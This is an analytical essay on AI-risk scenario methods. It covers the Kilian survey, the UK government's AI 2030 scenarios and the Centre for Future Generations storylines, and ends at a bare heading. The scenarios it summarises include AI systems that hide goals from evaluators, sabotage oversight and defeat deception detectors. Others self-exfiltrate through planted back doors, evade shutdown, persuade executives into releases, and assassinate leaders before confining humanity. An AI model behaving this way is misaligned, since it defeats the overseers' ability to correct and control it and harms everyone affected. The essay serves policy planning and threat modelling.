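Respondents gave advanced AI in 20 to 40 years an average likelihood of 66 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for under 20 years and 43 per cent for over 40. These figures add up to 151 per cent, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. They are average ratings of plausibility, useful mainly for ranking. Respondents thought that several companies and countries would probably share advanced AI (66 per cent) and that a single laboratory or state programme was less likely to be the only one to have it (38 per cent). A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days,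 scored 45 per cent for likelihood but 0.88 out of 1 for impact. Power-seeking by AI systems scored high on both, at 65 per cent and 0.84.

The questions were not always clear. Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" in an online comment and said it was his first. In the published definitions, the longest timeline is "greater than 50 years" rather than over 40, and the description beside it puts the arrival of advanced AI before 2040, wording presumably copied from the shortest timeline.

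### From ratings to scenarios

Kilian and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings for each condition, then averaged the conditions in pairs. AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive transition had 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair gets about 0.62 and 0.53. Each pair becomes a point on a graph of impact against likelihood. The k-means algorithm then places one centre per group on the graph, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Kilian explained in *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, his request for participants, that the user decides how many groups there will be. Kilian and colleagues therefore chose to have four scenarios.

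*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that researchers often build scenarios and quantify risks separately, so a study that attempts both is unusual. But averaging is a poor way to combine likelihoods. If 0.51 and 0.55 were probabilities of independent events, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28 per cent, rather than their average of 53 per cent. AI also cannot both stay much as it was in 2022 and leap to superintelligence in a few days, but averaging gives that pair a likelihood between the two individual ratings instead of zero.

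The consistency check should have removed such pairs, but it seems to have removed very few. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after it, yet the 46 conditions in the table make only 981 pairs across different dimensions. Their appendix adds a fifteenth item, with three routes to superintelligence, which brings the total to 49 conditions and 1,119 pairs, one fewer than they kept. The check therefore probably removed little more than pairs of conditions from the same dimension. If so, the study has the large grid of a morphological analysis but lacks the filtering of inconsistent pairs that makes the grid useful.

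### Four scenarios, from Balancing Act to Emergence

Kilian and colleagues assigned conditions to the four groups according to their scores and wrote a story for each.

Balancing Act is the lowest-impact scenario. After the COVID-19 pandemic, countries turn inward, the large AI companies lose their global lead, and AI improves only slightly. Misuse is the main danger, especially increasingly complex cyberattacks. Advanced AI arrives after about 2062, through a new method that an individual or small group discovers. Until then, people stay in control of AI systems largely because the systems are weak. Countries that have stopped cooperating would be badly prepared for the breakthrough, particularly if anyone could copy it.

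In the Accelerating Change scenario, AI improves fast but without a sudden jump, and reaches an advanced level between about 2042 and 2062. Technology companies consolidate their hold on various industries, and power passes from states to corporations. At the extreme, no government can control these companies, so governance control is lost even if every AI system obeys its owner. Oddly, governance and safety standards improve in this scenario. Kilian and colleagues admit that some of its conditions fit together less intuitively, but present this as a source of unusual combinations. It could equally mean that they missed an inconsistent pair of conditions.

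The Shadow Intelligent Networks scenario draws on Eric Drexler's idea that advanced AI may consist of many specialised services rather than one general agent. The individual systems are limited, but they communicate across networks such as smart electricity grids, and together they can do things that none could do alone. Respondents gave this kind of AI ecology a likelihood of 66 per cent, the highest of any capability condition. Control fails because there is no single system to correct, and an operator who switches off its own machines still cannot control a network with thousands of owners. The study classes the scenario as low impact, which is hard to reconcile with runaway systems on a power grid.

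Emergence is the least likely scenario and the most damaging. A state in East or South Asia is in an AI arms race, and its leading companies work with the military or are nationalized. Before 2042, a discovery allows AI to use existing computing power far more efficiently, and a fast takeoff follows. The system seeks power and may have hidden goals that its developers failed to detect. Outside institutions would probably have lost their influence earlier, when the research became secret, so governance control could fail before developers lose control of the system. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias among the respondents, which may partly explain why the worst scenario is set in Asia.

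### Whose opinions the clusters contain

Because the groups follow the scores, conditions tend to be grouped with others that are similarly mild or alarming. For example, the only scenario with a fast takeoff also has an arms race. A government couldn't use these scenarios to test whether international inspections could survive a fast takeoff, although the grid contains many combinations that would allow it.

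Katzke raised a more basic objection in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. Even if the scenarios accurately describe clusters of expert forecasts, they predict the future only as well as the experts do. A reader replied that clusters could be more accurate than the forecasts themselves, for example when experts disagree about some underlying factor. That might be true of a method that grouped experts by their views and based each scenario on one group. But Kilian and colleagues averaged the experts' ratings before clustering. If half of the experts had rated a fast takeoff at 0.9 and half at zero, the average would have been 0.45, the same as if everybody had agreed on 0.45. Clustering cannot recover disagreement lost in the averaging. Ritchey remarked that the output of such an analysis is "no better than the quality of its input", and in this case the output seems, if anything, worse than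 the input.

The input is also old. Kilian and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 6 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The recent milestones they cite include PaLM, a language model that could explain its reasoning; DALL-E 2, an image generator; and Gato, which could caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. By October 2025, according to figures that Hobbs and colleagues used for the OECD, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours.

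This has weakened the Balancing Act scenario most. AI has advanced since 2022, and the leading companies have kept developing it. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level of capability than the respondents had in mind. In 2022, much of the evidence on agential risk came from games, such as an OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects and build shelters. Current systems also provide examples, at least under the looser definitions of loss of control.

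The timelines are harder to judge because the study describes advanced AI in two ways, as agents that can do a substantial share of cognitive tasks and as a system that can do most of them. The agents of 2026 arguably already meet the looser description, sixteen years before 2042, the start of the period that respondents rated most likely. It is still unclear whether AI will meet the stricter description before then.

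*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer survey, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated the probability of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between 2025 and 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they adopt cost-effective safeguards. Even with the safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent for every risk and above 10 per cent for five of them. They rated competition and the centralisation of power among the most severe risks, which resemble the arms races and monopolies that worried the 2022 respondents. These are still opinions, and both groups may share the same mistakes, but the newer survey's questions are better because a planner can read the answers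 as probabilities and see how much difference the experts expect safeguards to make.

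## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser, also used morphological analysis, but on a grid small enough to check by hand. It made five scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and issued a revised set in June 2026. Both sets describe the world in 2030, mainly for civil servants who want to know how a policy would fare if AI developed differently than they expect.

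### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) grew out of preparations for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government, but worked quickly and warns that it may have missed some evidence.

The team started with 27 uncertainties, such as the supply of computing power, public feeling about AI and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, either large technology companies own most systems and control who uses them, or start-ups and open-source developers run many of them locally. On capability, AI either still waits for instructions and works under human oversight, or has become an early AGI that can set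 its own goals. The team called this two-way split "unrealistically binary" but needed it to limit the number of combinations.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every outcome of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all. The experts thought heavy use of AI fits best with safe systems, because people use what they trust, and with controlled access, because big companies are good at getting a technology adopted. They also thought low global cooperation fits with high capability, because powerful AI could set off an arms race.

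Most of these are tendencies rather than contradictions, which probably explains why as many as 13 of the 32 combinations (about 41 per cent) survived. Ritchey reports that 1 to 10 per cent survive in most models. The experts associated low cooperation with unsafe AI, but one scenario in the final set, AI Disrupts the Workforce, combines the highest possible score for safety with the lowest for cooperation. Keeping it was sensible, because a tendency can fail and a planner would want to know what happens then.

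Experts voted on the 13 combinations to help GO-Science choose five that were diverse and interesting enough, so the vote is not evidence that those five are more likely than the other eight. The team then scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, to allow for outcomes between the extremes, and wrote a full story for each scenario.

In one scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. Some agents pirate software or hijack computing power to finish a job. The large companies need only weeks to catch up, but by then anyone can get the tools. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using them to develop biological weapons.

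All five scenarios deliberately describe difficult futures. Most of the experts thought a good future would need government action, and the scenarios include no new UK policy, so GO-Science left out any that were largely favourable. The research company Thinks then discussed the five scenarios with members of the public, who put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. These views may partly reflect the scenarios they had just read.

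### The 2026 revision

For the new set, GO-Science worked with the government's science and technology department and its AI Security Institute. The UK Government decided that the original uncertainties still covered the main unknowns, but made some changes after peer review. The most important change added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. The first set had counted job losses as part of the level of AI use, although a country could use AI almost everywhere and still employ nearly everyone. The team also moved shortages of computing power and data from the access uncertainty to the capability one, and renamed "safety" to "security" and "use" to "adoption".

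Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, running from the lowest to the highest outcome the team considered plausible for 2030. AI is therefore substantially better than it was in 2026 even at 1 on capability, and some people still misuse it at 5 on security. The scales measure how much of something there is, although Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes each axis as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. A high score is welcome for security but unwelcome for labour displacement. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and everyone can afford the best systems, but whether this is welcome depends on what the systems can do.

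The UK Government says it used the same method for both sets, but it describes discarding combinations and voting on the rest only for the first. For the 2026 set, it describes rewriting the evidence, redefining the scales and testing the stories in workshops and peer review, but reports no new consistency test. Adding labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty with two extremes would double the combinations to 64 and create 20 new pairs of extremes. The team did consider how job losses relate to the other factors, noting for example that insecure systems need more human supervision and so displace fewer workers. Still, readers cannot tell whether a formal check would have ruled out any of the new scenarios.

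The new set is also not fully independent of the exercises described earlier. Hamish Hobbs, who worked on both OECD exercises, and Anton Korinek were among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on it. That overlap may partly explain why the British and OECD trajectories look alike.

### Five futures, three levels of capability

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
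|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data slow progress after 2028, and a fall in the market for AI investments holds back the economy for a while. AI still writes nearly all code and can finish some digital tasks that would take an experienced person days. This is the slowest UK scenario, yet its AI is well ahead of that in the slowest OECD scenario, where progress stalls at tasks that take a person four hours. Laws, the consequences of failure and public opposition limit what people let AI do. Agents sometimes delete emails or documents by mistake. Defences generally keep pace with attackers.

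AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, where conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Chinese models become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Many more companies can afford to build on AI, but so can criminals, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, including some projects that take a person a month or more. Allied governments have agreed on safety standards in response to dangerous incidents, but they struggle to confirm that countries comply. People are still involved in most tasks, partly because of the law and partly because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. Unemployment remains stable, and workers who use AI earn more.

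In Transformation Economy, AI has the same abilities, but two American companies supply the leading systems and most firms use them to replace staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, households spend less, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Together, these effects cancel out nearly all the growth that advanced AI should have brought.

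In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems largely automate AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the American government and the leading American companies controls access to them. China nationalises its AI sector and is close behind. Britain, as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gets limited access several months after the Americans.

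The first four scenarios form two pairs, with equal AI capability within each pair. This is useful because the OECD's four main paths differ only in capability. A minister who knew that AI would reach level 3 by 2030 still couldn't tell whether to expect stable employment or a recession. That depends on who owns the systems and whether firms use them to help workers or replace them.

### What the revision lost

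Four of the new scenarios have a close predecessor. The table shows the scores in the first set and then in the second.

| First set → second set | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
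| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

The scores are only roughly comparable because the team redefined the ends of the scales. The UK Government's list of changes also mistakenly shows access in Slow Burn rising from 1 to 2, when the score in the scenario itself is 3.

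The largest change is that AI is less safe in Take-Off than in the older Knife's Edge scenario. AI was mostly safe in Knife's Edge, though one system might have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully, whereas the leading system in Take-Off is misaligned. The UK Government explains that it merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped, and added Augmented Growth in its place to balance risks with opportunities.

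That merger removed the combination of very capable and widely accessible AI, which still matters. The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario scored 5 for both capability and access, but no 2026 scenario that scores above 1 for capability scores above 3 for access. Open-weight models trail the best systems by about 18 months in Transformation Economy, and the main developers have stopped releasing them in Take-Off. In the UK Government's own evidence, however, the current gap is around three months. A department concerned about very capable AI that anyone can download will need to write its own scenario.

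The merger also removed the only case in which AI was very capable but not widely used. The new scenarios assume that better AI generally leads to more adoption. The UK Government admits that high capability could coexist with low adoption, for instance if laws or public distrust kept companies from using AI, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

### How people lose control in three of the scenarios

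The security score alone is a poor guide to control. It covers whether AI pursues the goals its operators intend, whether people can monitor and stop it, whether they can understand its reasoning, and how much harm malicious users do with it. The score falls when an AI system resists its operators, but also when a fraudster uses a perfectly obedient one.

Take-Off has the lowest security score. During training, the leading AI system acquires goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and its developers don't notice. Because the United States is racing China, officials dismiss safety concerns and give the AI significant control over critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work. People nominally approve the big decisions, but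 they struggle to understand the AI's recommendations and almost always accept them.

A government that waited for a clear incident before acting would probably never act in this scenario. It would do better to respond to what it can see, such as an arms race or a critical system whose reasoning nobody can verify. Britain would be in trouble even if the AI were perfectly obedient, because the American partnership directs millions of AI workers and the UK has lost much of its influence over how anyone uses the technology. Whatever the AI is secretly planning, for the UK, governance control has already passed to the partnership.

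In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of systems that score only 1 for capability. The causes are misalignment, sabotage and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Some rogue systems have coordinated vast numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the same systems as weak at open-ended tasks and needing intermittent human help. Their uneven skills make it more believable, since they outperform experts at cybersecurity and can run a hacking campaign for weeks.

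Easy access also makes control harder. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, as a company could switch off one that runs only on its own computers, and users can easily remove its safeguards. Western governments have rules in this scenario, but the rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems, which amounts to a partial loss of governance control.

In Transformation Economy, AI systems generally do what their operators want, and managers keep the final say on strategy. But managers override AI less and less, and human influence over decisions gradually erodes. Anyone looking only for low security scores would miss this, because the scenario scores 4 for security. The UK Government puts the erosion under labour displacement, although its evidence on security lists the gradual outsourcing of decisions as one way people could lose control.

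It would also be difficult to measure, since people might override AI less often simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose it makes ten mistakes in a hundred decisions and staff correct all ten. If it later makes five and they correct only one, they are no longer supervising it well, but the log shows only that corrections fell from ten to one. An organisation could test its supervision by adding known errors to the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch.

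### Backcasting, stress testing and shocks

Both British sets come with three recommended exercises. The first is backcasting, or working backwards from a preferred future, which includes sorting the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence. Suppose officials want the shared safety standards of Augmented Growth by 2030, with a reliable way to check compliance. They might conclude that countries need to start inspections in 2029, after agreeing in 2028 on what inspectors can examine and beginning joint trials in 2027. The UK could offer its own laboratories for the trials straight away, but it would have to persuade other countries to open theirs.

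The team stress-tests a policy by asking which features of each scenario would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what to change now. Actions that help in several scenarios deserve priority.

The third exercise is to test a plan against shocks. The UK Government distinguishes between policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that unexpectedly stop, and events that officials don't expect at all. Its examples include a positive shock, universal support for industry safety standards. GO-Science had earlier suggested "wildcards", which it thought possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, governments rely so heavily on AI that technology companies can influence world events at least as effectively as states can. The first set of scenarios treated this loss of governance control as a shock to add to a scenario.

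### One policy in two scenarios

Suppose ministers propose that no company may sell access to a leading AI system in the UK until a government laboratory has tested it for three months.

In Transformation Economy, the laboratory's workload is manageable. If the two main suppliers each release four systems a year, it has eight tests to run, which two teams can complete at four each. Better methods for examining an AI's reasoning also make the tests more useful. But Britain depends on these companies and has little leverage over them. If they threatened to withhold their systems, ministers would probably shorten the wait. British firms would also object to getting each system three months after their foreign competitors. The rule would not address managers who stop overriding AI, because the systems they defer to would pass the tests.

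The same rule has almost the opposite problems in Open Frontier. If forty developers each release four systems a year, the laboratory has 160 tests to run and needs forty teams. It can at least download open-weight models without asking permission, but so can everyone else. Criminals will ignore the rule, and it doesn't apply to a company that downloads a free model, because the company hasn't bought anything. The company can also retrain the model after the laboratory has approved it, so that the version in use is no longer the one that passed.

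Ministers could put the main duty on the British organisations that use AI in hospitals, banks and power networks. Each would have to test the version it runs, report failures and keep a way of working without AI. This helps in both scenarios because Parliament has authority over a British hospital whether its AI comes from California or from a free download. The duty would be expensive for small organisations, and the government laboratory might do more good by helping them than by testing every new model. Sales approval could remain as an extra safeguard while there are few suppliers.

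A shock can then test the revised plan. Suppose the laboratory approves a system that behaved well in the tests because it was concealing its goals, as the leading system does in Take-Off. Approval would make matters worse because hospitals would trust the system more. Being able to work without AI would still help, provided staff had practised it.

### How departments have used the scenarios

The UK Government says that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely and that it remains in regular demand. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, joined workshops for the second. Their participation doesn't show that they changed any policy, and the only detailed example of use comes from the Department of Health and Social Care.

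The health department kept the framework but assumed high AI capability. It asked how the health and care system would use advanced AI and who would benefit, and redefined the other factors to fit that question. Global cooperation, for instance, came to include whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department then selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future and examined what each would mean for staff, patients and fairness. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible, and revised the scenarios based on their answers.

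This careful work shows that a department can adapt the general scenarios without starting again, but the account doesn't name a strategy that changed as a result. By assuming high capability, the department dropped Open Frontier, where rogue systems cause service outages and hostile groups attack critical infrastructure, even though a hospital would want to be ready for that. It also dropped Slow Burn, in which public opposition keeps AI out of some parts of health care, so money spent on early adoption could be wasted.

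### Leaving out British policy

The scenarios are supposed to exclude new action by the UK government, which gives a policy team a baseline for testing its own proposals. If Transformation Economy already contained a tax on AI profits, for example, a team testing its own tax would have to remove the existing one first. Unlike with the OECD's 2024 matrix, a team can also add a British safety law to any scenario without contradicting it.

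The scenarios are rather artificial because they assume the government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science itself calls implausible. In Transformation Economy, mass unemployment and large protests make AI the decisive political issue, and ministers still don't respond. A policy may look good compared with doing nothing but much less impressive compared with what a government would do anyway. A team could correct for this by testing its policy twice, once against the scenario as written and once with the government's existing plans added.

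Augmented Growth also departs from the rule, because the UK, as one of the Five Eyes nations, helps establish the international safety standards in that scenario. The scenario's better public services presumably need decisions by British ministers too. The most attractive of the five futures therefore already contains some of the policy that the exercise is meant to test. Officials who compared it with Transformation Economy might attribute the difference to luck, when part of it comes from government action.

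### Leaving out likelihoods

AI Scenarios 2030 declares the likelihood of each scenario outside its scope. Whether scenario writers should assign probabilities at all is disputed, but one practical reason not to do so here is that the five scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The future could combine parts of several or move from one to another. Transformation Economy, for example, ends with the possibility of sudden breakthroughs that would make it more like Take-Off. Probabilities for the scenarios would mean little unless someone first defined the boundaries between them.

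AI Scenarios 2030 still includes some judgements about likelihood. The UK Government expects the market for leading AI systems to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and nations compete, less likely. It also thinks human-level capabilities will probably arrive before reliable ways to align AI, at least in dangerous fields such as hacking, so the high security scores of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy look optimistic. These judgements are more informative than a table with five equal columns, but readers have to find them and work out which scenarios they affect.

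Departments can't avoid judging how likely a scenario is when they spend money. Suppose it would cost £100 million to make sure that hospitals can work without AI, and that this would save £1 billion if the AI systems failed and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of failure is above 10 per cent. The scenarios can help officials estimate the savings by showing what a failure might involve, but somebody still has to judge whether the chance of one is closer to 2 per cent or 20 per cent before deciding whether to spend the money.

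## Five storylines with ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The UK government's scenarios mostly describe the world in 2030, while the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels focused more on how the world might get there. It wrote five branching scenarios, each a single storyline that splits into two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes all ten in full for policymakers, with most events set between mid-2025 and 2032.

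### Nine yes-or-no questions

The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what an AI treaty should cover. It kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. The Centre for Future Generations' published tables account for only 22 of the 25.

The team dropped ten factors as "upstream", meaning they act mainly through other factors. A global recession, for example, would matter because it makes AI research harder to fund. The team dropped three more as "downstream", including job losses, which it expected to depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. In 2026, the UK team instead made labour displacement a factor of its own.

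| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses it for that |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent disasters such as an attack that kills over a million people |
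| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
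| US–China race | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on AI development |

Most of these definitions are precise enough to check in 2030, unlike those of most scenario writers. However, a lead of eleven months falls in the same category as a lead of one week and in the opposite category from a lead of thirteen months.

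### From 512 combinations to about ten

Nine factors with two answers each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team used morphological analysis to narrow these down, excluding pairs and triples of answers it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It published four such exclusions.

| Answers ruled out together | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, no scalable alignment | Misalignment matters less if AI stays fairly weak |
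| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no safety agreement | Both kinds of lead cannot exist at once while companies develop AI separately |
| Powerful open-weight models, no adequate guardrails | Cases of misuse are more relevant to policy |
| US–China race, no automated AI research | Governments would not race without rapid gains from AI research |

The Centre for Future Generations doesn't report how many combinations survived these rules, but the number follows from the pairings. The rules on alignment and on the race both involve automated research. If AI can automate research, all four combinations of alignment and the race are allowed. If it can't, the only one allowed is alignment solved and no race, so five of eight combinations remain. The rule on open-weight models leaves three of four combinations, and the rule on leads leaves seven of eight. No rule involves economically useful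 agents, so both answers remain. Applied strictly, the four rules therefore leave 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210 combinations.

The rules cut the number of combinations by a factor of about 2.4, and the team then cut it by a further factor of 21, to about ten. It grouped similar combinations and decided through discussion which kinds of world it had to include, such as one with a conflict between the United States and China. The team then asked whether changing another factor, such as the availability of open-weight models, would alter that story enough to matter for a decision. If not, it didn't write a separate scenario. An obvious fifth rule would exclude worlds in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't manage a six-step office task, since such AI surely could, but this would still leave 126 combinations to narrow down by judgement.

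Two of the published rules don't match their explanations. For one of them, the list of factors defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the explanation defines it as at least a year. The rule makes sense only with the first definition, because an American company could easily be a year ahead of everyone, including China. Even then, the rule excludes too much, because the definition of a narrow US lead would also cover cases with a Chinese front-runner.

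The rule on open-weight models is more confusing. The team says it left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. But the excluded pairing it lists combines these models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case it wanted to keep. The guardrails factor also covers only closed models, so it has little bearing on the misuse of open ones. Correcting either mistake still leaves 210 combinations, because each rule removes one cell, corrected or not.

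The team says it left out harmless open-weight models because they were less useful for policy, not because they were unlikely. A ban on open-weight models will therefore look better than it should when tested against these scenarios, because misuse occurs in every one where the models are powerful. The same problem affects the Centre for Future Generations' press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, which points to significant transformation in every scenario. A team that selects scenarios partly for their relevance to policymakers was unlikely to keep one in which little happens.

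### Where the storylines divide

The table follows the web version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. FrontierAI and the other companies in the stories are fictional.

| Storyline | Before it divides | What divides it | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data and investment run short, but specialised tools spread | The result of FrontierAI's last huge training run, in 2027 | A Bright Winter: the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and cheap AI becomes an ordinary tool | Decentralised Mayhem: the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and others remove its safeguards |
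| Big AI | Five American companies supply most AI agents | How the US restricts open-weight models in 2027 | The Agent Economy: Europe builds a competitive alternative | Silicon Blackmail: Europe has no alternative |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes, and the US and China later ban the release of more capable models | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI | Licensed Utopia: they do, and a treaty licenses a few companies | Unstable Pause: they don't, and the ban starts to give way in 2031 |
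| Arms Race | Both powers run state AI projects, and the US refuses a pause | How China moves against Taiwan in 2028 | Hot War: it invades | Multipolar World: it blockades the island, and a nuclear standoff ends in a truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development and by 2030 runs whole organisations | Whether the leading AI systems are really aligned | The Cognitive Revolution: most of them are | Loss of Control: most of them are not |

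Although the scenarios come from Brussels, no European government decides which of its two endings any storyline reaches. In Plateau and Diplomacy, the ending depends on a technical result. An American president decides the ending of Big AI, and a Chinese president decides that of Arms Race. In Take-off, the ending depends on goals the AI systems already have rather than on anyone's decision. European officials can still use the scenarios to prepare for either ending of a storyline, but they will find less in them about what would lead to one ending rather than the other.

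Diplomacy has the most detailed account of an AI system escaping. FrontierAI's agent, Nova, helps the company's engineers improve their security and secretly leaves itself ways back in. Months later, a user keeps telling it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its back doors, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and earns about $140,000 through scams and theft. FrontierAI discovers this only after an outside non-profit recognises Nova's writing style in the scam messages. The sum is trivial, but the public is frightened enough for governments to act.

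In 2029 another company, EthosAI, asks for a ban on models above a certain capability. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to bypass its safeguards, and it fears that one success could give terrorists a biological weapon. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried fourteen times would have a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The American and Chinese presidents agree to stop public releases but not internal development.

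In Unstable Pause, this compromise stops academics and foreign safety institutes from studying the most capable models. They have to test their ideas on older models that may not be capable enough to deceive anyone, while the companies keep improving their newer ones in private. This suggests that a government that wants to restrict releases should arrange access for outside researchers at the same time.

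### Nine factors on two axes

The introduction to the web version presents the five storylines through two variables before readers reach the nine factors: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Özcan and colleagues place the storylines on a chart with these axes, but warn that neither axis is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate.

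The reason is presumably practical, since nobody can draw nine dimensions and the two chosen axes separate the storylines reasonably well. But readers can easily mistake the chart for the method. For example, *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025), a short summary for the website aiworld.eu, describes the scenarios as based on the two variables.

The axes leave out alignment, misuse, the US–China race and international agreement, which decide much of what happens. For example, the two endings of Take-off belong at about the same point on the chart, because AI progress is equally fast in both and the same companies built the systems. But people are richer and healthier than ever in one ending, while machines confine them to reserves in the other.

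A fixed point also cannot show change over time. Loss of Control begins with several competing developers in two countries, which would put it towards the decentralised side, but ends with one system controlling everything. A regulator worried about concentration who looked only at the starting position would prepare for the wrong problem.

### Loss of Control

The trouble in this ending starts in 2027, well before anyone loses control. FrontierAI has stopped releasing its best model to skip the slow work on safeguards and use the model for its own research. A few employees notice that the company's AI systems almost never break a guideline, and they suspect the systems have learned to behave as their evaluators want. FrontierAI's "lie detectors" can't settle the matter because they use older models as their standard of honesty, and those models may have been deceptive too. Executives dismiss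 the concern, and researchers who persist get poor performance reviews or wait longer for security clearance.

Over the next two years people hand over authority to AI because it works. Pantheon, FrontierAI's collective of AI agents, becomes extremely good at persuasion and talks the chief executive into releasing it to the public. A Chinese company, UnboundAI, responds with a rival called Sage and lets anyone download two of its three versions. Companies that adopt either system quickly outpace those that don't. Some managers still overrule the AI in 2029, but by 2030 they mostly approve what it recommends because they have learned that it is nearly always right.

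In early 2032, small drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. Their replacements all want to build robots as fast as possible, and so do the surviving leaders, whose families have been threatened. People gradually realise that most advanced AI systems were misaligned and had been waiting until they controlled enough of the economy, the armed forces and digital infrastructure.

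But the systems do not share a goal. They have spent months negotiating because open conflict might destroy them all. They have agreed to build a successor, called Descendent, that will pursue a weighted compromise between their aims. Before they can trust it, they have to solve the alignment problem, which their makers failed to solve. This takes them six weeks. Some of the systems care about people, so the compromise includes safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. Life there is comfortable and pointless, and nobody may leave. By 2196 the human population is 220 million.

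The assassinations are the least convincing part. Systems whose advice people nearly always follow could presumably get their robot factories approved without killing anyone, and an open attack risks the resistance they have spent years avoiding. The earlier steps are much easier to believe and more useful to a planner, because at each one someone could have decided differently, for example by giving the safety staff a way to stop a release.

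People have also largely lost governance control before the story divides, and they don't recover it in the happier ending. In The Cognitive Revolution, AI systems consult people regularly and look after them well, but run an economy that nobody understands and sometimes put their own interest in mathematics ahead of human needs. People are safe in 2032 because most of the systems turned out to be benevolent. No institution ensured this, and none could have done much if the systems had turned out otherwise.

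### Silicon Blackmail

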